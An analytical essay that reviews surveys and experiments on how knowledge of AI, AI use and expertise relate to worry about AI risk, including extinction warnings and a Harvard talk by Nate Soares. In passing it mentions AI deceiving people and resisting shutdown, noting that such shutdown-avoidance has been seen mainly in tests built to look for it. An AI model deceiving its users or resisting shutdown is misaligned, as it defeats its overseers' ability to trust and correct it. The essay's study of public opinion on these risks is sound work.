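Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, is the main evidence that people who know more about AI worry more about it. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, so it would like to find that informed people share its fears.

Bryson Gillette listed 16 abilities and asked when, if ever, AI would have each one. Many people knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Deceiving people and resisting shutdown were the two abilities that most people failed to judge correctly. The firm classed the 24% of adults with at least 12 correct answers as high scorers, the 61% with 8 to 11 as moderate, and the remaining 15% as low.

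The survey also described "Superhuman AI", which would far outperform the best humans at almost any mental task. Respondents then judged whether various risks were good reasons not to develop it and whether benefits were good reasons to do so.

| Share who called it a good reason | High scorers | Moderate | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against: possible extinction of humanity | 79% | 65% | 48% |
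| Against: AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Against: power for whoever creates it | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| For: solving all major scientific challenges | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| For: creating abundance | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| For: ending disease, ageing and death | 55% | 60% | 55% |

The 31-point gap on extinction is far too large to be due to chance, which could account for about 7 points. Across all six risks in the survey, high scorers were on average 25 points more likely than low scorers to call a risk a good reason. The difference for the six benefits was only 8 points, so most of the gap is specific to the risks.

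The question's wording may have widened the gap between high and low scorers. Overall, 23% of adults said that possible extinction was a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may have meant this, but others were probably confused by the negatives and meant that extinction would be bad. People who do well in a quiz probably read more carefully and make this mistake less often. But the wording can't explain the whole gap, because a simpler question produced a similar one. About 67% of high scorers thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm without proper safeguards, compared with 30% of low scorers.

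More seriously, the quiz partly measured suspicion of AI. Someone who assumes the worst about AI would correctly answer that it can deceive people and resist being shut down, even without having read about either. The same person would probably also call the risks good reasons to stop. The quiz had only 16 questions, so two lucky answers could raise a moderate score to a high one.

The groups also differed in age and education. 53% of the high scorers had been to college, while 78% of the low scorers had not. 47% of the high scorers were 55 or older, and 36% of the low scorers were under 35. The published figures don't separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of age and education.

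Before answering, everyone read a description saying that many AI researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in only months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks". It also mentioned enormous benefits. The description may have raised concern in all three groups, so the 79% is a poor estimate of how many well-informed people would bring up extinction on their own. The difference between the groups is more reliable, since they all read the same text.

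People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert gave answers similar to those of the low scorers. In this group, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, compared with 39% of low scorers. And 36% expected something to prevent superhuman AI from ever being developed, compared with 31% of low scorers and 15% of high scorers.

Some of these people may be confident enthusiasts who know less than they think. Others may not have been paying attention. A respondent who clicks at random will usually score badly on the quiz and will sometimes choose "expert". The low scorers' answers fit this explanation well, because between 48% and 52% of them accepted each of the six risks of superhuman AI, as if they hardly distinguished between them. People with no opinion could also have produced this pattern.

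### Using AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that people who use AI more are less negative about it. In June and July 2026, it asked 1,320 American adults how often they had used AI in the past month and what impact they expected it to have over the next ten years. In the table, light users are people who used AI a few times at most, and heavy users are those who used it many times or almost every day.

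| Expected impact | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the United States: negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| On the United States: positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| On jobs: negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| On privacy and data security: negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| On education and skills: negative | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| On education and skills: positive | 14% | 23% | 44% |

Heavy users of AI were as likely as non-users to expect it to harm jobs and privacy, which are among the largest worries. But they were much more likely to expect it to help people learn, which is probably part of why they had a better view of its overall impact.

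Other studies found something similar. In the 2026 study *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, people with greater AI literacy considered automated medical decisions somewhat more helpful and fairer, but not significantly less risky. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans to rate their own readiness to understand and use AI. Those who rated themselves more ready saw more benefit (a correlation of 0.27) and less risk (−0.18). Both correlations are weak, and readiness accounts for only about 3% of the variation in perceived risk.

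Anthropic's large survey from late 2025 suggests a stronger link between using AI and worrying less about it. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. The figures for losing the ability to think for oneself were 46% and 62%. Annenberg may have found no difference on jobs because people can expect AI to destroy jobs without being personally worried about it. But Annenberg had also asked in February and March whether people worried about losing their own job or hours. Among those who were working, about 42% of heavy users and 46% of non-users did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

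#### Which came first?

As with trust in agents, people's attitudes to AI may affect how much they use it, as well as the other way round. In Anthropic's survey, about 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and at home, and they worried less about every harm listed. Nearly two thirds of them said they generally took up new technology early, compared with 30% of the public, so many of them were probably optimistic about AI before they first used a chatbot.

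Annenberg's two surveys may have the same problem. Non-users were more likely than heavy users to expect a negative impact, by 12 points in early spring 2026 and 25 points that summer. Over the same period, the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%. If people who disliked AI stopped using it, non-users would become more negative as a group and the remaining users less so, even if nobody changed their mind. Chance could also account for much of the change, since there were only 195 non-users in the spring survey and 253 in the summer one.

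Age is unlikely to explain the gap between users and non-users. Adults aged 30 to 49 were more than twice as likely as those over 65 to be heavy users (46% against 21%), and they were also more negative about AI's impact (42% against 30%). If age explained the gap, heavy users should have been the more negative group. Comparing people of the same age would probably widen the gap.

### Why the measures disagree

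People who use a chatbot every day learn that it can improve a letter or explain a tax form, but they probably never see it try to avoid being shut down, because researchers have mostly found such behaviour in tests designed to look for it. People learn about those tests by reading or hearing about them, which would explain why high scorers in the Future of Life Institute's survey used AI about as much as everyone else but saw more danger in it.

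The high scorers had also thought more about the subject, with 59% saying they often thought about AI's long-term effects on society. This fits the idea that learning about AI makes people worry, but worry could also lead people to follow news about AI.

How much people say they know about AI seems to depend more on how familiar they are with it than on how much they actually know. In the Rutgers test, daily users were far more confident than other people but scored about the same. Pollsters who ask people how much they know are therefore partly identifying frequent users, who tend to view AI more favourably.

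*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT considered AI riskier. This contradicts the common theory that people fear new technology because they don't understand it, and that better education would calm them. But the paper also cites studies in which people who knew more about technology trusted AI more. Trust and perceived risk are different, and people can rely on a chatbot for recipes while expecting more advanced systems to be dangerous.

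### Are experts less worried than the public?

Most direct comparisons find that AI researchers are less worried about AI than the public, though the best-known comparisons are now out of date. This suggests that knowing more about AI doesn't always make people more worried.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 researchers with papers at leading machine-learning conferences and 396 registered American voters. Both groups rated 18 scenarios, including loss of privacy, terrorist attacks and human extinction, on how likely each was in the next decade or two and how large its impact on society would be.

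Voters rated the harms as both more likely and higher in impact than the experts did. In the study's statistical model, the gap was about twice as large for impact as for likelihood. Voters also thought existential risks were more likely than the experts did, but both groups considered these risks less likely than economic or ethical harms, and more serious if they did occur. Voters were keener to slow AI down, while more of the experts wanted to maintain or increase its pace.

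The researchers emailed 8,000 experts and received 118 completed surveys, a response rate of about 1.5%. Those who replied could easily have been more or less worried than their colleagues. The voters came from an online platform, and their sample needed so much weighting that it was only about as informative as a random sample of 141 people.

Brauner and colleagues compared their German public sample with 119 academic AI experts, about two thirds of whom lived in Germany. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100% ("will not happen") to +100% ("will happen").

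The public and the experts fell on opposite sides of that midpoint on whether humans will lose control of AI, averaging +18% and −24%. On whether AI will destroy humanity, the averages were −20% and −76%, so the public leaned towards no and the experts came close to ruling it out. Only about 25 experts can have rated each statement, so an expert average could be off by about 25 points. Both gaps are larger than chance would normally produce, but their size is very uncertain.

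Experts also gave risk less weight than the public did when judging AI overall. In a model of these judgments, benefits counted about three times as much as risks for experts and about twice as much for the public. But experts gave higher risk ratings than the public did to AI dividing society and to AI knowing everything about them. Experts seem to have worried more than the public about some familiar harms and less about losing control.

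These findings don't establish that the public is overreacting. AI researchers earn their living from the field, and people who think it is too dangerous may never join it or may leave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist. Both studies also asked people to predict things that have not happened, so neither group's answers can be checked.

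#### Newer comparisons

These studies reflect views from before agents could do long tasks reliably, and the newer comparisons are less direct. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025. AI's current effect on society was seen as negative by 83% of the public and 46% of practitioners. For the longer term, the public was slightly less negative (77%) and practitioners slightly more so (51%).

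Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site. Most participants were European, over half were millennials, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. Their 83% figure is far above what representative polls have found, so it can't represent the public as a whole. The direction of the gap is more believable because it matches a much larger survey from 2024, in which Pew Research Center compared more than 5,000 American adults with over 1,000 people who had written AI papers and found the experts significantly more optimistic.

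Experts can expect much faster progress than the public does and still be just as worried about the results. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

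Among both members of the public and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also predicted higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. If the public came to share the staff's view of what AI will be able to do, they might therefore expect more unemployment. This gives some support to the idea that knowing about AI's abilities leads to worry, though the survey shows only a correlation. Anthropic's staff are also unusual among experts because they chose to work for a company that talks about AI's dangers while building it.

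The experts' worries are similar to those that other surveys found among the public, and in both groups several of the leading concerns involve people using AI to do harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts chose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), the centralisation of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). Even the top choice was far from a consensus, and each risk would have got 12.5% if the experts had chosen at random.

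### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Experiments can test whether information changes people's views, because researchers randomly choose who receives it. Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

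Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style similar across groups. Participants then rated several possible outcomes, including existential risks and present harms such as bias and misinformation.

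The table gives the effect of the catastrophic headlines. The last column is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
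| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The warning headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rose by 0.25 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. Whether or not they saw the headlines, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

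The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower. This was the largest change in the table, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose published figures imply that the true effect on perceived impact was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

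The "capability" question was also poorly worded. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, but someone could think AI capable of causing extinction without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, took the results as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". This goes too far, because the experiments measured what individuals thought right after reading a few headlines. They did not test whether months of coverage would have the same effect, or whether legislators and funders neglect present problems when they concentrate on extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as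 human, also makes the point about legislators and funders. Hoes was more careful than the essay, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

Still, the result fits the small survey by Travis M., in which people who worried more about one AI danger also tended to worry more about the others. Extinction warnings may add to a general unease about AI rather than shift attention from one danger to another.

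### What happened at the Harvard book talk

Reading headlines is a weak test of whether knowledge causes worry, because it gives people little time to follow an argument. The audience at Nate Soares's talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 had about an hour. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

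Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people before and after the event how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints.

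About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because the median could only move between the midpoints of the answer ranges. 61% of people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 moved up and 6 moved down, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

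| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed most. The fall among experts means very little, since it comes from two people who rated their own expertise. People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

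These results seem to support the idea that learning the arguments makes people more worried, but the estimates people gave before the talk complicate it. Those who had read a great deal about the subject gave much the same estimates as those who had read little. If the arguments had a large and lasting effect, people who already knew them should have given higher estimates. The effect may fade after a few weeks, or perhaps newcomers would attend a talk with that title only if they were already worried.

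The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in a 2024 survey. When AI researchers answered a very similar question about the probability of extinction or disempowerment in 2023, their median was 5%, a tenth of the audience's starting point, but unlike the audience, they were not asked to assume unimpeded development. Polls of the American public that year found medians both above and below 5%, so these numbers don't show whether experts or the public were more pessimistic.

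The lack of a control group is an equally serious problem. Everyone who completed both surveys attended the same event, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments. People knew what the speaker believed and may have felt they ought to move towards his view, even in an anonymous poll. Hearing other audience members express concern could have had the same effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this possible pressure, and Soares was in the awkward position of helping to measure the effect of his own talk.

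Forty people completed only the first survey. If people who were unconvinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the result exaggerates the talk's effect. The researchers could have avoided some of these problems by surveying a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it, so that nobody could compare a new answer with an old one. This would still not have separated the effect of the arguments from that of the atmosphere in the room, and only a later survey could have shown whether the change lasted.

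### Worry is not the same as wanting to act

Warnings may worry people without making them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants stronger public pressure for AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

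There are several proposed explanations for the weak response to extinction. People may avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. By contrast, a parent who reads about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot can picture the danger immediately. These explanations come from psychological research on other subjects, and the message test does not show which is right.

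The finding fits the headline experiments, because people can raise their estimate of a danger without wanting to campaign against it. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people in the AI safety community are unusual in being able to think about extinction and act on it. If so, an audience that chose to attend an evening event about human extinction is a poor guide to how most people would respond.
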